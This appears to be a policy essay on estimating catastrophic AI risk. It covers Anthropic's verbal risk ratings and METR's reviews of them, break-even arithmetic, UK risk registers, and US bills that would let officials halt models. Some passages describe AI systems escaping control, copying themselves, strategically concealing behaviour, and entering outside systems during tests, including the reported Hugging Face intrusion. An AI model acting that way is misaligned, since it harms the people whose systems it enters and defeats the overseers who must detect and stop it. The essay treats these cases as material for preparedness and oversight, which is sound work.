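Raising a rating because of uncertainty makes sense if the rating stands for an expected loss. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year if the company's safety argument is sound, and 1 in 100 if it is not. When the company is 99 percent sure of the argument, the overall chance is about 2 in 10,000. If some embarrassing incidents reduce its confidence to 95 percent, the overall chance triples to about 6 in 10,000, even though the argument has not changed.

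Mowshowitz thinks the total risk could never have been rated "very low". Anthropic rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as low, and a total can't be smaller than one of its parts. This objection holds only if "low" means the same thing for the part and the total, and he notes that "very low", "low" and "medium" have no strict definition. He would be inclined to say "medium".

### What a verbal rating can decide

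A risk rating without a number can still show whether risk is rising or falling, if the same people apply it in the same way. It can also trigger a rule, much as a capability threshold does. If a company decided in advance that any risk rated above "low" must go to its board, staff could follow the rule without knowing what probability "low" stood for. Under Anthropic's policy, a finding that industry-wide risk is "high" triggers extra duties, but a move from "very low" to "low" does not.

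A verbal rating may even settle a risk-benefit decision when the break-even probability is far from any probability the rating could mean. If a release is worth $10 billion a year and the worst plausible harm is $100 billion, the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm unless the release adds at least 10 percentage points to the yearly chance of that harm. Hardly anyone would call an increase that large "low", so a rating of "low" may be enough to settle the decision.

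With a loss of $20 trillion and the same $10 billion benefit, the break-even probability is 1 in 2,000. Two directors may agree that the probability is "low", but one may take that to mean 1 in 10,000 and vote to release the model, while the other may take it to mean 1 in 500 and vote against. They may not realise why they disagree.

Combining verbal probability ratings makes the result even less precise. Anthropic calls unknown pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" and thinks its precautions would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from it. If "very unlikely" could mean anything from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the precautions could fail 20 to 50 percent of the time, the chance that such misalignment exists and the precautions fail is between 0.02 and 2.5 percent, a 125-fold range. That range doesn't account for how much harm would follow.

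### METR's reviews

Outsiders can check whether the evidence supports a risk rating. In a February report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research "very low" for Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models. METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to some non-public material and concluded that it did not adequately support the rating. METR found significant problems in the overall argument and noted that it rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

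Even if all 16 people surveyed had agreed, the survey could not have ruled out, at 95 percent confidence, that as many as 17 percent of similar staff disagreed. That calculation assumes the responses are independent, but colleagues who use the same model on similar work don't form their opinions independently.

METR's finding was about the safety argument, and the risk itself may still have been very low. How much a weak argument matters depends on the decision. If a company has promised not to proceed without a strong safety argument, a weak one is enough to stop it. If the company is comparing risk with benefit, a weak argument widens the range of probabilities it has to consider, and it must check whether that range includes the break-even point.

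In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress caused by automation. Anthropic had judged that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. A company that follows its thresholds would have to act on a plausible crossing even when everyone agrees that the present risk is low. METR published the review in November, almost four months after July 15.

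A review's reliability depends partly on what the reviewers could see and how much control the company had over publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, says METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low. For the November review, METR had extensive non-public data, and Anthropic could redact only non-public information.

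### Numbers for one threat, and a verdict on the whole company

In August, Anthropic gave rough probabilities for novel chemical and biological weapons. It estimated a 1 to 10 percent chance that a given threat actor attempts to develop one, a 1 to 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5 to 20 percent chance that a successful developer's weapon is used within a decade, deliberately or by accident. Its highest overall estimate was 1 in 50 per decade, or about 0.2 percent a year, and it cited estimates as low as 1 in 20,000.

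Ten threat actors would produce both ends of that range. The three high figures multiply to 0.2 percent per actor, or 2 percent for ten, and the three low figures multiply to 1 in 200,000 per actor, or 1 in 20,000 for ten.

Anthropic remarks that a 1 percent yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. If that figure is $200 billion, the event would cost $20 trillion, and the range above, 0.0005 to 0.2 percent a year, implies an expected loss of between $100 million and $40 billion a year. If a new model would raise the chance by a tenth, it would add between $10 million and $4 billion a year to the expected loss. A release worth $1 billion a year would be worth more than the added loss at the low end of that range and less at the high end, so a better estimate could change the decision.

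Mowshowitz thinks the inputs are too low. He argues that large states would be much more likely to try if they expected to succeed, and that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. He is most critical of the 5 to 20 percent figure, because dangerous agents can also escape by accident.

Anthropic did not use these numbers in its overall verdict. In February it wrote that the risk from each priority threat was low. Given these low risks, it concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test" because the work kept it in a position to do potentially beneficial things. It reached the same conclusion in August, when the benefits it listed included delaying the wide release of Claude Mythos Preview, supporting safety legislation, and publishing information about its models and their risks. It also acknowledged as a drawback that its success speeds up other developers,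 who learn from its research, use its models in their own work, and sometimes train on Claude's outputs without permission.

These lists have no common unit, so nobody can subtract one from the other. Mowshowitz sees merit in several of the benefits but notes that Anthropic can't be objective about its own case. The verdict is also about whether the company should keep operating, not whether it should release a particular model. If nine releases each did $5 billion of net good and a tenth did $3 billion of net harm, the company would have done $42 billion of net good overall, but it still shouldn't have released the tenth model.

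### Marginal risk

*Marginal risk* is the risk that one model adds to the risk other available models and tools already pose. In the formula above, it is the difference between *q*₁ and *q*₀, and *q*₀ has to apply to a world in which rival models exist. A company might therefore release a model even when the total risk from AI is high, on the grounds that withholding it would hardly reduce that risk.

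Testers can sometimes show, without estimating any likelihood, that releasing a model would add almost no risk. If a freely available model gives attackers the same help in the same tests, one more such model makes little difference. Otherwise, the company has to compare the likelihood of a catastrophe with and without its model.

Each company can correctly compare the risk with and without its own model, and all of them can still be misled. Suppose five companies have equally capable models, and an attacker needs only one. The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.2 percent if none of the models is available, and 1 percent if any of them is. The first company to release adds 0.8 percentage points, and the other four add nothing. Once all five models are out, withdrawing any one of them would not change the risk, but withdrawing all five would reduce it to 0.2 percent.

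This argument helps the leading company least, because no equivalent model is available yet. The company may say that rivals would catch up in six months anyway. In the example, its release would then add 0.8 percentage points a year for half a year, which raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.4 percentage points. If the release also helps rivals catch up sooner, as Anthropic's list of costs suggests, the increase is larger.

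Anthropic's policy includes some protection against misuse of the marginal-risk argument. If Anthropic finds that AI systems like its own pose a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors' and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

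Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve a Risk Report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect most of the board. When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the decision to people further from the daily competition, but it doesn't give them a better estimate of *q*₀.

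### Building an estimate from attack steps

Two papers that the nonprofit SaferAI's researchers published in December 2025 set out to supply the missing numbers. Murray, Barrett and colleagues, in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describe a procedure with six steps:

1. Define a harmful scenario.
2. Break it down into quantities that someone can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
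4. Choose indicators of what a model can do, such as its scores on standard tests.
5. Estimate how each score would change the quantities.
6. Combine the results into a statement such as "there is an X percent chance of more than Y dollars of damage a year".

The procedure starts from a severity scenario and adds likelihoods to it. Barrett, Murray and colleagues, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. For each, they estimated how AI affects the number of attackers, how often they attack, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage. Some estimates came from human experts in a Delphi study, in which participants answer, see a summary of the group's answers and may then revise their own. Others came from AI models asked to play the part of experts. The researchers then combined the estimates by random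 draws, as Abrahamsson did for the ammonia leak. They found that AI made attacks more effective, faster and able to reach more targets, though how it helped varied by kind of attack.

Suppose 50 groups each attempt four attacks a year, and an attack succeeds only if it gets through six stages, each with a 50 percent chance of success. About 1.6 percent of attempts succeed, or about three a year. Suppose that with AI, 60 groups make five attempts each, and the chance of success at each stage rises to 60 percent. About 4.7 percent of attempts then succeed, or about 14 a year. No input rose by more than a quarter, but the number of successful attacks more than quadrupled.

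Errors multiply in the same way. If the true figure for each stage with AI is 65 percent instead of 60, there will be 23 successful attacks a year.

Using AI models as experts makes it easy to repeat the exercise for every new model and test score. But asking one AI model the same question 100 times only averages out the random variation in its answers. Any error it makes every time will remain, and the narrow spread of answers may make the estimate look more reliable than it is. The human panel is a partial check on this, as long as its members did not rely on the same AI models.

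### What the experts estimated for epidemics

For *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. It asked them about the risk of an epidemic that people cause, deliberately or by accident, and that kills more than 100,000.

| Situation | Median expert's estimate of the yearly chance |
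|---|---|
| Without the specified AI abilities | 0.3% |
| With them | 1.5% |
| With them and with safeguards | 0.4% |

One of the specified abilities was for an AI model to match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. The safeguards combined mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material with protections on the AI models themselves.

The estimates make it possible to calculate what the safeguards are worth, which a word such as "low" does not. Without safeguards, AI adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year. The safeguards remove 1.1 of those points, saving at least 1,100 expected lives a year. US agencies value preventing one death at $10 million, so the safeguards are worth at least $11 billion a year. An AI developer could not credit its filters with all of this benefit, because the figure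 also depends on the companies that sell DNA. The calculation also subtracts one median from another, which only approximates the difference a typical expert would estimate.

These figures are compatible with Anthropic's 0.2 percent a year because Anthropic considered only novel weapons with effects at least comparable to COVID-19, while the survey covered any epidemic of human origin with more than 100,000 deaths.

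### The objection that the numbers are guesses

No record of AI-assisted epidemics exists, so an expert's estimate of 1.5 percent is partly a guess. The survey also gives reason to be cautious about the experts' judgement. Most of them expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, indicated that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so in 2025.

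A company that rates a risk "low" instead of estimating its probability is still guessing, and critics find it harder to say where the guess went wrong. Mowshowitz could say which of Anthropic's three inputs for novel weapons he found too low, and whether correcting each one would raise or lower the answer. When he disagreed with the rating for misalignment, he could only propose another word. A decision maker can also compare a numerical estimate with the break-even point to see whether the guess matters to the decision.

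Some inputs to a probability estimate may become less speculative. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in October that the company had seen and blocked potential attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. A count of blocked attempts is evidence of how many people try, though it leaves out people the filters missed and people who used another model.

The objection does hold against a single figure given without a range, such as the midpoint of Anthropic's 400-fold range for novel weapons. A company with a range that wide can look for better evidence, or it can choose by a rule such as minimax regret and say so openly.

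### The objection that the total is missing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers advanced AI extremely dangerous, argues that companies are overconfident if their safety frameworks don't estimate total risk. A company may examine a few dangers, find each acceptable, and go ahead without estimating the combined risk.

Suppose the break-even point for a release is an annual risk of 1 in 2,000, and each of Anthropic's eight pathways adds a risk of 1 in 10,000. Each pathway's risk is below the break-even point, but their combined risk is about 1 in 1,250, which is too high for release. Unlisted dangers would add more. Anthropic claims that its eight pathways are sufficient to cover misalignment risk, which Mowshowitz disputes. He also finds it odd that the report leaves cyberattacks out of the main threats.

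The institute's argument is right about risk-benefit decisions, because the benefit has to outweigh all of the risk. It is weaker against a standard that a model must meet before release. OpenAI did not need an estimate of total risk to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. But if the model had passed, the company could not have cited the result as proof that the total risk was acceptable.

A company's estimate of total risk may be poor, because the part that covers unforeseen dangers will rest on the weakest evidence. An outside reviewer could at least guard against the company's interest in a low figure by estimating the total separately and publishing both estimates.

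### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its safety and security chapter, signatories that make the most advanced models agree to analyse four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they must estimate the probability and severity of the harm.

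The estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The permitted examples include a one-word score such as "moderate" or "critical" and a grid that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. A rating like Anthropic's is therefore in an acceptable format.

Signatories to the Code must also decide beforehand what level of risk they will accept, and they must not proceed with a model whose risk they find unacceptable. They define the levels by what a model can do and may add risk estimates, so a company can meet this part of the Code mainly through capability thresholds. The Code's example of a risk estimate pairs a range of probabilities with a range of damage in euros, which would be enough for a break-even calculation.

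## Government preparedness for AI misuse and loss of control

Suppose an AI-assisted cyberattack disables 12 hospital networks in one country on the same day. Each network needs 20 specialists to rebuild its systems, so the state needs 240 but has only 180. That shortfall of 60 is the same whether such attacks come every five years or every 5,000. The state could rebuild nine networks at once, and if each took ten days, the other three would be restored only after 20 days. AI might let attackers hit more hospital networks at once, and each additional network would require 20 more specialists.

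Hiring 60 more responders would cost $15 million a year and avert $300 million of loss in such an attack. By the break-even formula, they are worth hiring only if the chance of the attack exceeds 5 percent a year, assuming they have no other use. But they could also rebuild hospital systems after a faulty software update. If the attack and an equally damaging update failure each had a 3 percent yearly chance, the responders would save an expected $18 million a year, which is more than they cost.

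The health minister might still prefer to spend the $15 million on a pandemic stockpile. If the stockpile would avert $1 billion of loss in a pandemic, the responders should come first only when the attack is more than 3.3 times as likely as the pandemic in a given year. Even detailed descriptions of both events would not show how their probabilities compare.

### Scenario and score in the UK register

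The UK government compares 95 risks in the July 2026 edition of its National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of it once officials have excluded highly unlikely extremes. They then score the scenario's impact and likelihood, each from 1 to 5.

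UKAuthority's *Government highlights cyber threat to health and social care* describes an earlier edition's worst case for health and social care as ransomware that spread rapidly and affected at least half of the sector's systems. A hospital planner can use that scenario to work out how many networks and responders to plan for without looking at the likelihood score. The score is for comparing the attack with other risks, such as a flood or a pandemic.

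Using the same kind of scenario for every risk also makes the comparison fairer. According to evidence published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials ask for a reasonable worst case for each risk so that they don't compare the best case of one with the worst case of another. Choosing the scenario still involves a rough judgement of likelihood, as it did for the town's earthquake.

The likelihood score covers two years for malicious risks, such as cyberattacks, and five years for other risks, because malicious threats can change faster. An attack and a pandemic with the same score therefore have different yearly chances. This table converts the scores to yearly chances, assuming that the chance is the same every year.

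| Score | Chance over the whole period | Yearly chance of an attack | Yearly chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 13.4% | Over 5.6% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 2.5–13.4% | 1.0–5.6% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.5–2.5% | 0.2–1.0% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.1–0.5% | 0.04–0.2% |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.04% |

A likelihood score can be enough to decide whether to hire the 60 responders. The state should hire them at a score of 5 but not at 3 or below. A score of 4 covers a range that includes the break-even chance of 5 percent a year, so officials need a better estimate. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that a cyberattack on a water company, a new scenario in the register's 2026 edition, has a likelihood of 5 to 25 percent, which is a score of 4.

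The scores are less useful for choosing between the responders and the stockpile. The responders are the better choice only if the hospital attack is more than 3.3 times as likely as a pandemic in a given year. The register gives a pandemic a 4. If the attack also scored 4, it could be anywhere from half as likely to 13 times as likely. Even if it scored 5, it might be only 2.4 times as likely. Only a score of 3 or below would settle the choice, in favour of the stockpile.

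The verbal labels don't clarify the scores, because the guide calls the pandemic's 5 to 25 percent likelihood "high" while Infosecurity Magazine reports the label for the same range as "highly unlikely".

NHS England, which runs the health service in England, has faced a real version of the minister's choice. HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026) reports that NHS England's board ranked a cyber incident above a pandemic on its own registers, although the national register treats a pandemic as one of the country's most significant risks. In March, the board had questioned how its preparedness work matched those registers, according to NHS England's *Risk management*.

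The two rankings can both be right, because the national register covers harm to the whole country, while NHS England's registers cover harm to the organisation after allowing for preparations it has already made. Neither ranking shows where additional spending would do the most good.

### How officials score an attacker

Departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from records and models. Attacks need another method, and the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* describes the one used for the 2023 edition. Officials judge the attackers' intent and capability and the targets' vulnerability, then combine the three into one percentage that they can plot beside the figure for a flood.

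This percentage mixes the likelihood of an event with performance once the event occurs. Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that someone attempts the hospital attack within two years, and a 10 percent chance that an attempt succeeds. If officials multiplied the two, they would get 4 percent, a score of 3. As with the border detector, tests could check the 10 percent but not the 40 percent.

The mixture also affects how the score responds to AI. If AI tools doubled the chance that an attempt succeeds, the result would be 8 percent and the score would rise to 4. The yearly chance would rise from 2 to about 4.1 percent, still below the 5 percent at which the extra responders are worth hiring. On these figures, a minister would be wrong to hire them because the score had risen, though a small further increase in the yearly chance would justify hiring them.

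Experts estimate the probability of the attackers' choices, as they did in the 2006 US bioterrorism assessment. If officials update only the hospital score after hospitals strengthen their defences, they will miss any shift in attacks to water companies.

### Where AI appears in the register

The 2026 edition treats AI mainly as a *chronic* risk, a long-term challenge like climate change that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method. They must also consider how AI affects *acute* risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The guide's example is that AI can automate cyberattacks, make them faster and lower the skill they require.

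For misuse, it is sensible to plan from existing attack scenarios. An AI-assisted attack on hospitals needs the same responders as any other attack that disables the same systems, so a separate "AI attack" scenario would largely duplicate the existing one. AI mostly changes the likelihood of an attack and the number of targets. The Cabinet Office's method for the 2023 National Risk Register likewise aimed to produce a range of scenarios that officials could use to plan for common consequences, whatever the cause.

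Loss of control fits less well, because a model that keeps running after its developer has tried to stop it requires steps that a flood or a hospital attack does not, such as finding every copy and ordering the owners of the computers to shut them down. In February 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the next edition would include such scenarios. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the science and technology department's own AI risk register already included them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The guide to the edition that followed does not mention loss of control among the new or most significant risks.

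A separate AI register is enough for planning, because a department can test its response against a scenario that no other register includes. To divide a national budget, however, officials need to score that scenario on the same scale as pandemics and floods. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 put AI security incidents on the same list as earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025).

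### Testing a plan for loss of control

Planners can prepare for an event without knowing when it will happen or exactly what form it will take. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) borrowed this approach from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning and applied it to three scenarios for the US government, including loss of control.

Suppose a model copies itself to a computer outside its developer's control, and the number of computers it runs on doubles every day. The state's response team can shut down at most 100 computers at once, and it must shut down every computer running the model at the same time, because any it misses will start the doubling again. The model will be on 64 computers after six days and 128 after seven, so the team has six days to act.

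If the developer needs a day to alert the government, and the government needs another day to find an official with the authority to order the shutdown, the developer must notice the escape within four days. If noticing takes a week, the plan fails even if every later step is instant.

Officials can use this calculation to see which delay to work on first, and vary the scenario to find other gaps. If the copies run on computers in three countries, the team needs a contact with shutdown powers in each. If nobody at the developer knows whom to call at night, the alert may take two days instead of one, and the time left for noticing falls to three days.

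A crisis exercise can test the human part of such a plan. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that the research organisation RAND ran four times, in which participants acted as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a "robot insurgency". Repeating an exercise can show whether different groups get stuck at the same point.

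### Sorting RAND's recommendations

The most direct advice on this subject also comes from RAND. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that governments and companies had no common framework for analysing loss of control and no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little outside checking. The paper warned that containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed, as happens after the sixth day in the invented case.

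Each of their main recommendations has a part that a severity scenario can support and a part that depends on likelihood.

| Recommendation | What a scenario can show | What depends on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a definition and on criteria for detection | Whether monitors would recognise the event in time | How many false alarms to tolerate |
| Track computing resources | Whether tracking would reveal the copies | Whether it justifies the burden on ordinary users |
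| Set escalation procedures and hold regular exercises | Whether the right official would hear in time | How often to hold exercises |
| Require reports and protect whistleblowers | Whether officials would learn of an event the developer kept quiet about | How much paperwork is worth demanding |
| Prepare rapid and flexible containment | Whether an order would reach every computer | How large a team to fund, how soon, and ahead of what |

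The cheap measures on this list are easy to justify. If writing down who may order a shutdown costs $100,000 a year and would avert $1 billion of harm in a loss-of-control event, it breaks even when the chance of such an event is 1 in 10,000 a year. A response team on duty day and night might cost $50 million a year. If it would avert the same $1 billion, it breaks even when the chance is 5 percent a year. Officials who agree about the first measure may well disagree about the second.

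Detection criteria need particular care, because deciding to act on a warning does not ensure that there will be one. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, proposes a set of warning levels. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in models that are in use, level 4 includes measurable harm or evidence that a model is strategically concealing its behaviour, and level 5 is a fundamental failure of control with few options left for containment. A plan that starts at level 5 would fail the sufficiency test above, so a scenario gives a reason to act earlier.

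Acting earlier means acting on more false alarms. Suppose an alarm sounds falsely once a year, never misses a real event, and real events happen once in 50 years. About 2 percent of alarms are then genuine. If a shutdown costs $50 million and would avert $10 billion of harm, it is worthwhile when the chance that the alarm is genuine exceeds 0.5 percent, so officials should act. If real events happen once in 1,000 years, only about 0.1 percent of alarms are genuine, and officials should first look for more evidence.

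*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides catastrophic loss of control into cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it calls for immediate investment in resilience, to limit in advance what an AI system could attack. The scenario of irreversible loss of control supports acting in advance, since only measures taken beforehand can help if nobody can regain control afterwards. But the case for investing immediately also needs a judgement of how likely such an event is in the next few years compared with later.

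Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of the economy. If several a year are likely, a response team passes the break-even test without a precise estimate. This argument works for frequent, moderate incidents but not for an event that nobody has seen.

### What the 2026 incidents add

Several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered outside systems during tests. These incidents are the closest thing to a record, but they may be a poor basis for estimating likelihood.

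Without the number of tests, a count of incidents gives no rate, so nobody can tell whether the models, or the companies' precautions, are getting better or worse. Suppose one developer reports four incidents in 400,000 tests and another reports one in 10,000. The rates are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so the developer with fewer incidents has the worse record.

Anthropic disclosed three website hacks in 141,006 occasions of unintended internet access, a rough rate of one in 47,000. But on most of those occasions, a model may have had no reason to look beyond its test. If models looked for outside targets only 1,000 times, the relevant rate for a model attempting an attack would be 1 in 333.

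The count of incidents may be too low. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a US think tank, describes an incident in which OpenAI's models left their closed test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CNAS writes that available evidence suggests OpenAI did not know this had happened until about a week later, when Hugging Face described the incident publicly. Incidents that victims don't notice may never be counted. A developer that searches all its records will also report more incidents than one that waits for complaints, even if their models behave identically.

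Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from the rate of test incidents also requires knowing how likely an incident is to grow into one. Suppose there are 20 test incidents a year, and between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 would grow into a catastrophe. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then between 0.02 and 2 percent. Better counting would make the figure of 20 more accurate, but almost all the uncertainty is in the chance that an incident grows, which counting contained incidents does not measure.

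The incidents are much more useful for writing scenarios. One confirmed case is enough to show that a model can enter an outside company's systems and that its developer can miss it. Planners can also use the week that OpenAI apparently took to notice instead of guessing the delay. In the invented case, the developer had four days to notice, so a week would have been three days too long.

### Two federal bills and one standard

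Governments also need a legal power to stop a dangerous model, and legislators have to decide what evidence should trigger it. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent. The harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damage or 50 people killed or seriously injured, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court.

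Those figures are a severity threshold, and a scenario can show whether an attack would pass it. But to decide whether harm is "foreseeable and imminent", a judge has to form a view of how probable it is and how soon it might come.

The main AI safety bill already before Congress uses almost the same threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of harm on that scale. Read literally, this means the risk has to exist now, but the harm may be years away.

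The FRONTIER Act's definition could change which models officials can stop. Suppose one model has a 2 percent chance, over the next five years, of helping with an attack that kills 100,000 people, and another has a 60 percent chance, within a month, of helping with one that kills 60. The expected deaths are 2,000 for the first model and 36 for the second. A judge who takes "imminent" to mean probable and soon would block only the second. Under the Act's definition, officials could argue that the first also qualifies if 2 percent counts as "material", but the definition does not set a percentage.

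The bills differ most in who has to act when the evidence is unclear.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A federal court | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Finding needed to stop a model at once | That the risk is foreseeable and imminent | A preliminary finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| How long the first order lasts | A matter for the court | Up to 45 days in most cases |
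| What follows | The court process | A hearing if the developer asks for one, then a final order of up to 90 days, which the Secretary can renew |

At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supports the order, and developers could challenge a final order in court. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that no other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

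Congress has passed neither bill. Obernolte and Trahan's bill was pending in a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January. Anthropic has called its draft's wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it will rewrite it. Semafor reported in September that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were working on another bill, which Cruz said would address catastrophic biological and nuclear risks. State laws such as California's focus on making developers publish safety frameworks, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

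### The case for a likelihood trigger

Stopping a model deprives its users of something valuable, and a government could abuse the power to punish a company it dislikes. Requiring officials to show a likelihood of serious harm guards against both. This standard also takes safeguards into account, because a model with a dangerous ability may pose little risk if nobody can use that ability. And it can cover dangers that no tester thought of, as long as they lead to one of the listed kinds of harm.

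If the government must prove a model's risk in court before blocking it, it may have to prove something nobody can measure. The probability of harm at which blocking becomes worthwhile can lie well inside the range that the evidence allows, so a judge who requires proof will leave the model available. Shakeel Hashim, who writes for the newsletter Transformer, criticised Anthropic's draft for making a model much harder to block. Waiting for better evidence is also dangerous when the harm can't be undone. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, no court order can recall every copy.

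The FRONTIER Act also uses likelihood for ordinary decisions about release. It treats safeguards as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the "probability and magnitude" of both. Licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers against this test, which requires comparing risks and benefits in a way that verbal ratings often can't settle.

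Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, objects that developers would make the first decision themselves, even though they have a strong incentive to release. Outside assessors would help only if they were willing to choose probabilities the developer dislikes. Anthropic's draft does not require evaluators to be licensed, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that they would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

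### The case for a capability trigger

A law could instead ban companies from releasing a model that can break into a specified hardened network unaided, unless its safeguards have withstood a specified attacker. Officials would not have to estimate how many criminals would use the model. A few successful runs would be enough to show that it can break in, as they were when the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Companies could run the same test before spending money on a launch, and a court would settle a question of fact instead of a forecast.

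The FRONTIER Act contains a weaker version of this idea. It would require large developers to publish thresholds for judging whether a model has a capability that could pose a catastrophic risk, and to explain how they use the results when deciding whether to release the model. The developer would make the release decision, not the government.

A capability trigger may block a model that mostly helps defenders, or one whose abilities are already freely available elsewhere, and it will miss any dangerous ability that has no test. It also becomes outdated quickly. A law written in early 2026 around the institute's simpler test network would have applied to no model until April, and by December two models had solved a far harder network. A regulator would need the power to change the test, and each change would require judging which abilities are likely to lead to harm.

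A government also needs enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a framework proposed by OpenAI would require the US government's AI testing centre to examine models before release but would not let the centre block them. Developers could also release their models if the centre missed its deadline. If the centre could examine three models a month and companies submitted five, two could be released untested, however dangerous they were. Legislators can check a bill for this kind of shortfall before passing it.

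The two triggers can work together. A capability test suits routine decisions before release, when there is time to run it and the developer can be required to prove that its safeguards work. A finding of imminent risk suits an emergency that no test anticipated, provided officials can act on a rough estimate. If the evidence puts the yearly chance of catastrophe anywhere from 0.1 to 5 percent, neither side can prove its case, so the outcome depends on which side has the legal burden of proof.
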